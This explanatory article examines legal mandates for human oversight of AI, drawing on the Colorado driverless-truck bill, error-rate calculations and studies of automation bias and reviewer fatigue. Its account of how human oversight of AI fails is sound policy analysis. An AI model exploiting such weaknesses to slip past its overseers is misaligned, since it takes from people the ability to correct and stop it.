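# Requiring human oversight of AI: what it protects, what it costs, and whether to ban unsupervised operation

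## What human oversight rules require and what counts as unsupervised operation

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements by which people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. An oversight mandate is a legal duty to have a person approve, watch or be able to override a system. Such mandates are common. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty government policies that require human oversight of algorithmic decisions or involvement in them. The mandates vary widely in strength. Some only let people request a human review after a computer has rejected their claim, while others forbid a system to run unless someone is watching it.

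In May 2026 the Colorado legislature passed a strict oversight bill for self-driving heavy trucks. The vote was 59 to 4 in the House and 27 to 8 in the Senate, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026). The bill would have required a licensed commercial driver in the cab of any truck rated at 26,001 pounds (about 11.8 tonnes) or more while it drove itself on a highway. The driver would have had to monitor the driving and step in to avoid anything illegal or unsafe. Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill on 28 May. He wrote that it "risks preventing Coloradans from being on the cutting edge of innovation", according to the Miami Herald's *Gov. Jared Polis' first vetoes of year include social media warrants bill* (2026). His office had offered to accept a narrower rule for cases such as oversized vehicles, school buses and hazardous loads,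 but the offer failed.

Should the law ban a machine from working unsupervised if it can do the job by itself? If so, which machines should the ban cover, and what evidence should be enough to lift it?

### In, on and over the loop

Human oversight is usually described by treating a decision as a loop from observation to action and saying where the person stands in relation to it. For example, a company might use software to screen job applications. With a human in the loop, the software proposes rejections, and a recruiter must approve each one before it is sent. With a human on the loop, the software sends the rejections itself while a recruiter monitors them and can hold one back or halt the run. With a human over the loop, a manager sets the criteria and reads the overall figures every quarter but never looks at individual applications. If nobody does any of this, people are "off" the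 loop.

Usage varies, so the meaning of these terms may differ between statutes. Crootof and colleagues put anyone who can intervene in an individual decision "in" the loop, including people who merely rubber-stamp decisions and many whom others would call "on" the loop. They chose this broad definition because lawmakers often put someone into a process without checking that the person can do anything useful there. Under narrower definitions, the Colorado driver would have been on the loop, since the truck changes lanes without the driver's approval.

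### What "unsupervised" leaves in place

A system operates unsupervised when no person approves or watches its individual decisions as they happen. Screening software that a manager reviews only once a quarter is therefore unsupervised, and so is a truck with an empty cab that nobody monitors from a control room. The term describes how people oversee a machine, not how capable it is. The same truck with the same software could be supervised in one state and unsupervised in another.

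Unsupervised operation is unrelated to unsupervised learning, which means training a model on examples that nobody has labelled with the right answer. A model can run with or without human oversight whether or not its training data was labelled.

Unsupervised operation also comes in degrees. A company that lets software reject applicants with no one watching can still cap daily rejections, log each one, set an alarm for a jump in the rejection rate, and give someone a switch to stop the system. Each of these measures adds some indirect human oversight, and a law that simply bans "unsupervised operation" leaves open how many would be enough. The Colorado bill avoided this ambiguity by requiring the supervisor to be in the cab, so a person watching several trucks from an office would not have satisfied it.

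Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, sort these arrangements by separating control from oversight. Control aims to prevent failures before or during operation, as when an engineer programs a limit in advance or a driver steers. Oversight aims to detect and correct failures, either through management and policy or after the event, as when an auditor reads the logs or an applicant appeals to a human reviewer. They call the two together supervision, which is roughly what a statute means by "human oversight". Timing does not fully separate the two, because they also count live monitoring as "active" oversight. The Colorado driver would have exercised oversight while watching the road and control when taking the wheel.

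The distinction between oversight and control matters because oversight alone prevents nothing. An alarm about an unusual rejection rate helps only if the person who hears it can stop the software. Control can work without a person. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers keep it safe by setting its limits beforehand. Aviation combines the two methods. Automatic flight guidance may operate only within specified altitudes, speeds and weather, and the crew can also intervene.

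Manheim and Homewood argue that preset limits work when the designers know the system and can specify every situation in which a limit must apply. When the setting changes or the range of possible actions is open, designers cannot do this, and continuing human judgement is needed. That judgement is effective only if the overseer understands what the system is doing and can act before the harm occurs. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a language model that edits a large codebase. Tests can check the result, but watching the edits as they happen achieves little because even the code's own developers often cannot foresee what a change will do. Such a system may not be well suited to either preset limits or human oversight, and requiring someone to watch it does not make the oversight effective.

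Whether an operation counts as unsupervised also depends on where the system ends. If a machine makes parts and an inspector rejects the bad ones, the production line can be described as a single system with a human in the loop, or as an unsupervised machine followed by a separate check. Manheim and Homewood point out that management chooses between these descriptions. A company could therefore change its legal position by describing the same production line differently, unless the rule specifies where the system ends.

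### Four kinds of rule

The weakest kind of rule gives people a right to human review after an automated decision. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, includes this right for certain decisions. The system runs unsupervised until somebody objects, so the protection depends on people knowing they can object and doing so.

A more demanding rule requires that oversight be made possible, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for the systems the Act classes as high-risk. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, criticises laws of this type for requiring the presence of oversight while neglecting the capacity for it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, describe that capacity using a four-part test from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. Effective overseers have the power to intervene,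 know enough to recognise a risk, are in command of themselves (which rules out exhaustion), and want to do the job properly. A law can require a stop button more easily than it can require alertness or motivation.

The next kind of requirement is a duty to approve each decision, which puts a human in the loop in the strict sense. Htin cites SB 833, a Californian legislative proposal that would require human approval before an AI system carries out actions in critical infrastructure. The software can still analyse and propose, but its proposals have no effect until a person approves them.

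The strongest rule is a ban on unsupervised operation, which forbids a system to run unless a person approves or watches its decisions. The Colorado bill is an example. It required less of the driver from moment to moment than an approval duty requires of a recruiter or a grid operator, because the driver could sit through an uneventful journey without deciding anything. It ranks higher because the truck could not run without the driver. This ranking is rough, since an approval duty that covered every small action of a fast system could halt it just as surely.

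### What the person is there to do

Lawmakers who require human oversight seldom specify what role the human should play. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles and stress that one person may fill several at once. Most of the examples below are theirs.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, adapt a general answer to an unusual case, counteract bias | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes a blood transfusion, because the patient refuses transfusions |
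| Resilience | Take over, or shut the system down, when it fails | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot puts the aircraft into a dive |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that the affected person can accept or contest | An official explains a refusal of parole |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as a person and not as a data record | A human decision-maker considers a case that will shape someone's life |
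| Accountability | Carry the legal or moral responsibility | A physician has the final say over software that only recommends |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | An employee ticks a box to confirm a review |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader must approve each high-frequency trade |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job in human hands | A medical association insists that AI should assist doctors and not replace them |
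| Interface | Connect the system with its users | A clerk explains the software's questions to a claimant |

Several of these purposes have nothing to do with accuracy. A regulator who wants friction has accepted a slower system, and one who wants to preserve jobs gets the whole benefit from the person's presence, even if that person never improves a decision. As Crootof and colleagues argue, nobody can tell whether the human is helping without knowing the purpose, so the purpose has to be clear before the evidence is considered.

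A rule can serve one purpose and fail another. Crootof and colleagues report sixteen known cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than a second before a crash. A human driver was formally in charge at the moment of impact, so someone could be held accountable, but no driver can correct anything in under a second. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for a person in this position, who takes the blame for an outcome they had no real means of changing.

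Michigan's unemployment agency is a less extreme case. Its MIDAS software flagged people for benefit fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often nobody checked, and began seizing tax refunds and wages when no answer came, all without human involvement. An audit later found that 93 per cent of these determinations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human reviewer had taken part. These rates come from ordinary casework, not an experiment, so the gap between them is a poor measure of what the reviewers contributed. But 44 per cent is far too high an error rate for accusations of fraud, and an agency with that record could truthfully have said that a person had looked at each file. After a class action, the state promised to involve a human in every fraud determination, but how many errors this corrects depends on what the reviewer can see and do.

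Bills that require a human driver in autonomous trucks openly combine safety and employment aims. A California State Assembly analysis of one such bill, AB 2286, quotes the bill's author warning that heavy autonomous vehicles could injure and kill Californians and also displace large parts of the workforce. Good evidence that drivers in the cab prevent no crashes would defeat the safety argument but leave the jobs argument intact. Colorado's bill would have expired in September 2031, after a report by the chief of the State Patrol. The final text from the Colorado General Assembly would have required the chief to study the law's effects on commercial vehicle safety but not on employment, although the union campaigning for such a law had cited both jobs and safety.

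### The two positions

Supporters of mandates hold that a machine able to do serious harm should not operate without someone there to stop it. Software meets situations its makers did not foresee, and a trained person may understand the context better than the machine does. Supporters also argue that people who are harmed are owed someone who can answer for it, and that humans should make some grave decisions regardless of error rates. The Teamsters (2025), the union that represents many American truck drivers, urged Polis to sign an earlier Colorado bill to protect both livelihoods and road safety. Some supporters also argue that the public should have to consent. Dean Modecker, an officer of a Teamsters local, said in a statement carried by TechDash's *Colorado Teamsters Demand Statewide Referendum on Driverless Trucks* that residents "deserve a say as to whether we want unsupervised AVs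 in our communities" (AVs are autonomous vehicles). Supporters would keep the person in place until the company that wants to remove them has met the burden of proof.

Opponents reply that the human is often the weaker part of the system. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (2026) told Colorado's senators that automated trucks do not drink, text or fall asleep, and that requiring an observer in each one would "effectively prohibit" the business. Overseers may go along with a machine even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. They may also override a correct output with an incorrect one. Htin adds that a regulator who demands a task people cannot reliably perform is setting them up to break the law. If the machine already does better alone, a mandate adds expense and makes outcomes worse, and accident reports do not record the loss to people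 who would have benefited from cheaper or safer service. Opponents also object that a ban can perpetuate itself, because a system that never runs alone cannot build up the record that would show whether it can.

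## Testing whether a human overseer reduces errors

A human overseer can correct an AI's error or replace a correct output with an incorrect one, which is a wrong override. Supporters of oversight mandates usually have corrections in mind, while opponents usually have wrong overrides in mind. A short calculation combines the two effects on accuracy.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a system errs at rate e. An overseer corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly overrides a share f of its correct outputs. The errors left at the end are the ones the overseer missed plus the ones the overseer introduced:

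final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Oversight lowers the error rate only if c·e is greater than f(1 − e). An accurate system produces far more right answers than wrong ones, so even a small f can add more errors than the overseer corrects. The table shows the results over 10,000 decisions for an overseer who corrects half of all errors and wrongly overrides 1% of correct outputs.

| | System errs 10% of the time | System errs 1% of the time |
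|---|---|---|
| Errors the system makes | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors the overseer corrects | 500 | 50 |
| Correct outputs the overseer spoils | 90 | 99 |
| Errors that remain | 590 (5.9%) | 149 (1.49%) |

The same person, working equally well, cuts errors by 41 per cent in one job and raises them by 49 per cent in the other. Oversight breaks even when the software's error rate is f/(c + f), here about 2 per cent. A mandate can therefore reduce errors when a legislature passes it but add them later as the software improves, even if the overseers stay just as good.

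Counting errors treats every mistake as equally bad. With each side of the condition weighted by harm, oversight helps if c·e·M exceeds f(1 − e)·W, where M is the average harm of the machine errors that the overseer corrects and W is the average harm of a wrong override. For the 1 per cent system, oversight reduces total harm once M is more than about twice W.

Supervision can reduce total harm even when it adds errors, if it might stop a rare catastrophe. If each ordinary error does one unit of harm, and one of the 1 per cent system's 100 errors is a catastrophe that does 1,000, the system running alone does 1,099 units of harm. An overseer with an even chance of stopping any error, including the catastrophe, lowers the expected total to about 649, although the number of errors rises. Even a 5 per cent chance of stopping the catastrophe would be enough to keep supervision from increasing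 the expected harm. But a driver who gets control back less than a second before a crash has almost no chance of preventing it, and if the overseer has no chance of stopping the catastrophe, supervision raises the total to about 1,149.

Wrong overrides can also be catastrophic. The overseer of the 10 per cent system makes 90 of them. If in one of them a driver grabs the wheel and swerves into a bus, causing 1,000 units of harm, total harm rises from 1,000 to 1,589 units, even though the number of errors falls by 41 per cent.

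For a dangerous machine, then, the average c matters less than the share of catastrophic errors that the overseer stops. Ordinary trials can rarely measure that share, because a few hundred decisions will seldom include an error that happens once in 10,000.

### What experiments have measured

Many studies with favourable results for people working with AI compare those people with people working alone. That comparison helps a hospital decide whether to buy software, but a legislator weighing an oversight mandate needs to compare the supervised system with the same system running unsupervised, and the result can be quite different.

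*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. People with AI did much better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference in standard deviations), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, so most of the experiments resemble systems with a human in the loop.

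The average combines two opposite results. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying images of birds. People got 55 per cent of the reviews right alone and 69 per cent with the AI, four points below the AI alone. With the birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, so adding them cut the AI's error rate from 27 per cent to 10 per cent.

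Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. The effects varied widely between experiments, but the pattern is still a problem for oversight mandates. The AI in these experiments dates from 2023 or earlier, and as systems improve, more tasks are likely to become ones where adding a person lowers accuracy.

A more recent experiment reports enough detail to calculate c and f. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer multiple-choice questions unaided, then showed them an AI system's answers, with citations, and let them revise their own. Over 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

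That is a success by the usual comparison, but the final error rate was 17.4 per cent, higher than the 12.5 per cent that would have resulted from accepting every AI answer. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those 92, so c was about 34 per cent. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases that the AI had got right, so f was about 10 per cent. With these values of c and f, the physicians' involvement would have reduced errors only if the AI had been wrong more than about 24 per cent of the time.

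These physicians were not acting as overseers, however. In 61 of the 67 cases, they had answered wrongly before seeing the AI's answer and did not switch to it. People who saw the AI's answer first might override it less often, but they might also catch fewer of its errors. The questions also came from question banks, so the physicians could not examine a patient to get information the AI lacked.

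Randomised trials of diagnosis with language models give less clear results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. A 2025 trial by the same group found that physicians with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues reported in 2026 that physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but again had no clear advantage over the AI alone. These trials don't show that physicians made the AI's answers worse, but a regulator could not cite them as evidence that a doctor's review makes the AI more accurate.

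Some researchers plant errors and count how many of them people catch. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. When the AI rating was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct one 19.8 per cent of the time and very experienced readers 45.5 per cent. These figures correspond roughly to c in the formula. When the AI rating was correct, both groups were right about 80 per cent of the time.

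In the lung pathology trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read cases with and without AI, and a wrong AI output led them into a harmful error in only 0.2 per cent of observations. That figure is a share of all observations, including those in which the AI was right, whereas Dratsch and colleagues' figures cover only cases with wrong advice. The low rate is good news for patients, but it could reflect either alert pathologists or an AI that was seldom wrong.

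An overseer might protect fairness as well as accuracy. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether oversight prevents discrimination in hiring and lending. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and asked each to choose between the two applicants in each of 12 pairs. A third decided alone, a third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

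Participants were equally likely to follow the fair model and the generic model. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and human oversight did not stop the generic model's discrimination. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

The pay scheme may explain part of this result. Participants earned more if their chosen applicant had done well at a sums test or had repaid more money, and the generic model predicted both better. Real recruiters and lenders have a similar incentive. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

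### Where people have added safety

One of the more favourable results for human judgement comes from the courts. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses a randomised trial in which a single judge received a computer's risk assessment in some pretrial cases and not in others. It finds that replacing the judge with the risk score, or with a language model, would have made the decisions less accurate, but a trial of one judge cannot show whether this holds in all courts. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that researchers know little about how different judges respond to them.

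Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied child protection, where a mistake can leave a child with an abuser. The American county in their trial receives more reports of abuse and neglect than it can investigate, so teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which families to visit. They choose about 30 per cent. The trial had 4,681 observations. For a random selection of cases, the teams could see an algorithm's score from 1 to 20, which used past records to predict how likely the child was to end up in foster care. They were free to ignore it. Children whose cases came with a score had 21 per cent fewer injury-related hospital admissions than the other children.

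This shows that the algorithm helped the workers. It is harder to establish whether the workers also improved on the algorithm, because legal constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills therefore modelled one, assuming that the algorithm would select the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores for investigation. In the best case for the algorithm, they assumed that no child would be worse off for missing a visit the workers had made. Even then, the algorithm alone did not do better than the workers using it. Under realistic assumptions, the workers using the algorithm did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

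This seems to be because the workers had information the algorithm lacked. The algorithm used only past records, while the workers also had the caller's account of what was happening now. With access to the score, they got better at picking out the children who would go on to be harmed, though they did not send more investigators to high-scoring children. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the team's notes recorded uncertainty. An overseer with extra information has grounds for disagreeing with the machine. The dermatologists had much weaker grounds, because they saw the same written question as the AI and were less accurate at answering it.

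Even a low c can be worth having if the errors caught are important. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three X-ray experiments in which a human working with a team of AI agents detected 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the subordinate agents' errors. In one case, the human noticed that the measurements had drifted towards one of the sample's structures at the expense of another, which led the agents to find and fix a bias in how they were collecting data. The human also made mistakes, including supplying the wrong data folder, which the lead agent caught.

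### Why overseers miss errors

Automation bias takes two forms. People fail to act because the system has raised no alarm, or they follow its advice even though other information contradicts it (Green, 2021, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). Green cites police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system and judged them correct three times as often as they were.

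Reviewers find it harder to reject AI output that looks well supported. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, there were 48 cases in which the physician had the right answer and the AI had the wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the cases were grouped by the physicians' own judgments of the citations, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, oversight rules often call for explanations to help reviewers, and in this experiment physicians reviewed wrong answers less well when they thought the AI had provided supporting evidence.

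Attention also declines when errors are rare. Someone who has watched a system get hundreds of cases right has little reason to look hard at the next one. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, describes a radiologist who, after the hundredth scan, is confirming the machine's finding instead of reading the image. It also cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55 per cent of the time, even though they could have checked information that would have exposed the fault. A related problem is approval fatigue, in which people click through a software agent's requests for permission.

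If c falls as the system improves, the earlier calculation underestimated the final error rate. Suppose the person watching the 1 per cent system grows bored and catches 20 per cent of errors instead of 50. The final error rate then rises from 1.49 to 1.79 per cent. A bored overseer may also override less. If they approve everything, c and f are both zero, so the machine's error rate stays the same and the overseer only adds cost. Experiments with planted errors may overestimate how many errors overseers catch for the same reason. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study saw a wrong rating in 30 per cent of cases, whereas someone supervising a good system might wait weeks for one.

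*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathology experts with and without time pressure. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples and then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake, and 38, or about 7 per cent of all assessments, replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The rate of these new errors was about the same under time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth. A test that counted only how often people followed the AI would have missed this loss of accuracy. The finding rests on descriptive statistics because the filtered sample was too small for formal tests.

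The last cause, loss of skill, develops more slowly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then rely on those same people to handle whatever the machine cannot. That work is often the hardest part of the task, and operators get little practice at it because the machine does the routine work that used to maintain their skills.

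Evidence from medicine is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. The researchers compared only procedures done without AI, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 highly experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn cancerous) in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

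The study was observational, and Zhou notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but this difference should have raised detection, so it cannot explain the fall. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per procedure did not change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

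A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before and 27.2 per cent afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. They may still have lost a little skill, but the result is hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish estimate. But the AI had not improved the experienced doctors' detection rate while they used it, so perhaps they never came to depend on it. Bainbridge's worry remains plausible for overseers who stop doing the work altogether, which neither the Polish nor the Norwegian doctors did.

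### Green's critique and the attempts to fix oversight

Green surveyed 41 policies that required or recommended human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies assign them. Green also argued that, because policymakers assume people can, oversight makes defective algorithms look acceptable and shifts blame for their errors from the officials who chose them to the front-line staff who use them. On this view, an oversight mandate can be worse than no mandate, because without one an agency might have had to fix the algorithm or give it up.

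Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of warnings about it. The court praised such tools for their accuracy but also warned that they might be inaccurate, which gave judges little guidance on when to disagree with the program. It also upheld the sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green responds that there is no point in using a score if it doesn't affect the decision.

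The first flaw is an empirical claim, and it is too sweeping because the child protection workers and the judge in the pretrial trial seem to have done what Green says people mostly cannot do. The second flaw is harder to test. Green supports it with cases, which cannot show how many bad algorithms agencies would have rejected if the law had not offered human oversight as a safeguard.

The main reply to Green is that overseers fail because organisations set them up badly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that effective oversight requires deliberately designing the people's role, the technology and the organisation together. Researchers have tested parts of this argument.

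Training evidently does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of each group did so. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for physicians who got unaltered advice, an adjusted gap of 14 points. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether training reduces the bias.

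Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not restore their accuracy.

Specific warnings have worked. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, again with errors in three of six recommendations. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on such problems and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The ratings came from three other language models, so part of the gain came from a second machine check that showed physicians where to look. A regulator might reasonably ask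 whether that check could have blocked the bad recommendations by itself.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking the work of software agents. With the existing display, a long list of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that mattered. The researchers then designed a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. That is dangerous in an overseer, and a company that relied on a survey of its reviewers would have judged the new display a success.

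Other parts of the reply remain largely untested. *Stuck on Suggestions* varied the time available, but none of these trials varied how many cases a reviewer handles in a day or how long a shift lasts. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without the AI, as pilots have, but presents no trial of it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving people and machines separate parts of a task, so that nobody has to second-guess a complete decision. They found only three experiments that did this, and the average gain was small and could have been due to chance.

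Green proposes "institutional oversight". An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public would have to approve the system before it ran. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, similarly advised the EU not to rely on human oversight where it fails to prevent harm in tests. Both proposals would allow an overseer like the child protection team if someone had measured what the team adds.

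### When checking means doing the work again

That measurement is easiest when the system gives a short answer that turns out right or wrong, but many public bodies now use general-purpose AI built on large language models to write summaries and analyses. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) use the case of policing to argue that a human in the loop cannot work for many of these tasks.

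A traditional policing tool produces something like a risk score with a known error rate. The officer does not have to repeat the calculation, only decide whether the score makes sense given what else is known about the case. A language model that summarises witness statements does work the officer would otherwise do. To check whether the summary has left out an important detail, the officer has to read all the statements, which removes the time saving. Without reading them, the officer cannot vouch for the summary. Relins and Birks conclude that police forces cannot have both the full saving in labour and the full protection of human review. They call for a pause on operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until researchers have developed ways to evaluate it for particular police tasks.

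Their argument also undermines the formula, because e, c and f are all undefined without an agreed standard for a good summary. Relins and Birks did not run an experiment, but the officer they describe has the same difficulty as the participants who missed small, important errors in an agent's list of steps.

The argument holds only if checking takes about as much work as doing the task, and it often takes less. An officer can compare a quotation with its source in seconds, and a programmer can run code to test it. Relins and Birks answer that quick checks cover only what is easy to check, and they cite research in which code that passed its automated tests was often still unfit for use. A police force could instead read a random sample of case files in full and compare them with the summaries. This would give a rough estimate of how often the summaries are misleading, with far less work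 than checking every file, but it would protect only the people whose files were in the sample.

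## Counting what mandatory intervention costs

Under an oversight mandate, somebody has to pay for the overseers' time, and each decision takes longer because it waits for a person, even if the overseers never make a mistake. Reviewers also block some good outputs. If the need for a person makes a product too expensive or rules it out, its users get the benefits years later or never. An agency can measure the time reviewers spend directly, but it can only estimate these delayed or lost benefits by modeling the future.

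### Reviewers' time

Suppose a company's software makes 10,000 decisions a day and the law requires a person to approve each one. At three minutes per decision, approval takes 500 hours a day. Someone who reviews for seven hours a day gets through 140 decisions, so the company needs about 71 reviewers working every day, plus others to cover holidays and sickness.

The company can reduce this cost by giving reviewers less time. At 30 seconds per decision, it would need only 12 reviewers, but they would probably catch fewer errors. A mandate without a time requirement leaves that choice to the company.

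Whether the 500 hours are worthwhile depends on how accurate the software is. The overseer in the earlier error calculation corrects half of the software's errors and spoils 1 per cent of its correct outputs. If the software errs 10 per cent of the time, review removes a net 410 errors a day, at about 1.2 hours of work each. If it errs 3 per cent of the time, review removes a net 53, at more than nine hours each. At 1 per cent, the 500 hours of review add a net 49 errors. Nine hours of work might be justified to save a family from wrongly losing its benefits, but few people would think it justified to stop a badly aimed advertisement.

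Reviewing only the 1,000 decisions about which the software is least certain would take 50 hours. That could catch a large share of the errors if the software's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. The other 9,000 decisions would go unsupervised, which a strict approval duty would not allow.

### Why some decisions cannot wait

Approval also delays each decision by at least three minutes. If applications arrive around the clock and reviewers keep office hours, one submitted on Friday evening waits until Monday. A loan applicant can usually tolerate that wait, since the facts of the application will be much the same on Monday.

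Machinery is different because the process keeps changing while a reviewer decides. A system that optimises a physical process repeatedly measures the process's current state, calculates the best action for that state, and acts. Requiring approval adds a wait before each action, so the action suits conditions that have passed by the time it takes effect. If the wait is longer than the interval between measurements, a new proposal arrives before the reviewer has dealt with the last one, and the queue keeps growing. The operator must then either slow the controller down, which loses some of the benefit of frequent adjustment, or let the reviewer approve proposals without properly checking them.

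Some systems must respond faster than a person can review their decisions. The Nordic electricity grid has a fast reserve to steady its frequency, and participants must respond within 700 milliseconds, which is too short for a person to read a request for approval. *GridPilot* (2026) describes a prototype that adjusts the power use of AI computing hardware to help steady the frequency. On a machine with three graphics processors, the median response took 97 milliseconds and the slowest of 90 trials took 101. The fastest response follows a fixed rule that bypasses the prototype's predictive layers, so engineers control it in advance, as they do with a car's fuel injection.

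Cooling a building leaves more time for review. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and approving them at three minutes each would occupy two reviewers. A large site could afford that, but the reviewers could check very little. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that compares 100,000 possible combinations of 12 settings before each action. A reviewer could confirm that the chosen combination lies within safe limits, which software does faster, but could not tell in three minutes whether another combination would have used less energy.

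### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to cool Google's data centres with less energy. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. They learned some useful practices, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment, but found that carrying out the advice took too much effort. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) announced that the AI was now controlling the cooling directly, without human approval.

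Every five minutes, the new system took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different actions would affect energy use. Among the actions that met its safety constraints, it chose the one with the lowest predicted use. As training data accumulated over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency over the historical baseline grew from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent.

That saving was measured against the cooling before AI control, not against the same AI with operators approving its proposals. Google had reported a larger saving, 40 per cent, for the 2016 recommendations, but *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised that figure for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. So Google's experience is decent evidence that approval took a lot of operators' time and that the AI could save energy without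 it, but it is no evidence that approval reduced the savings.

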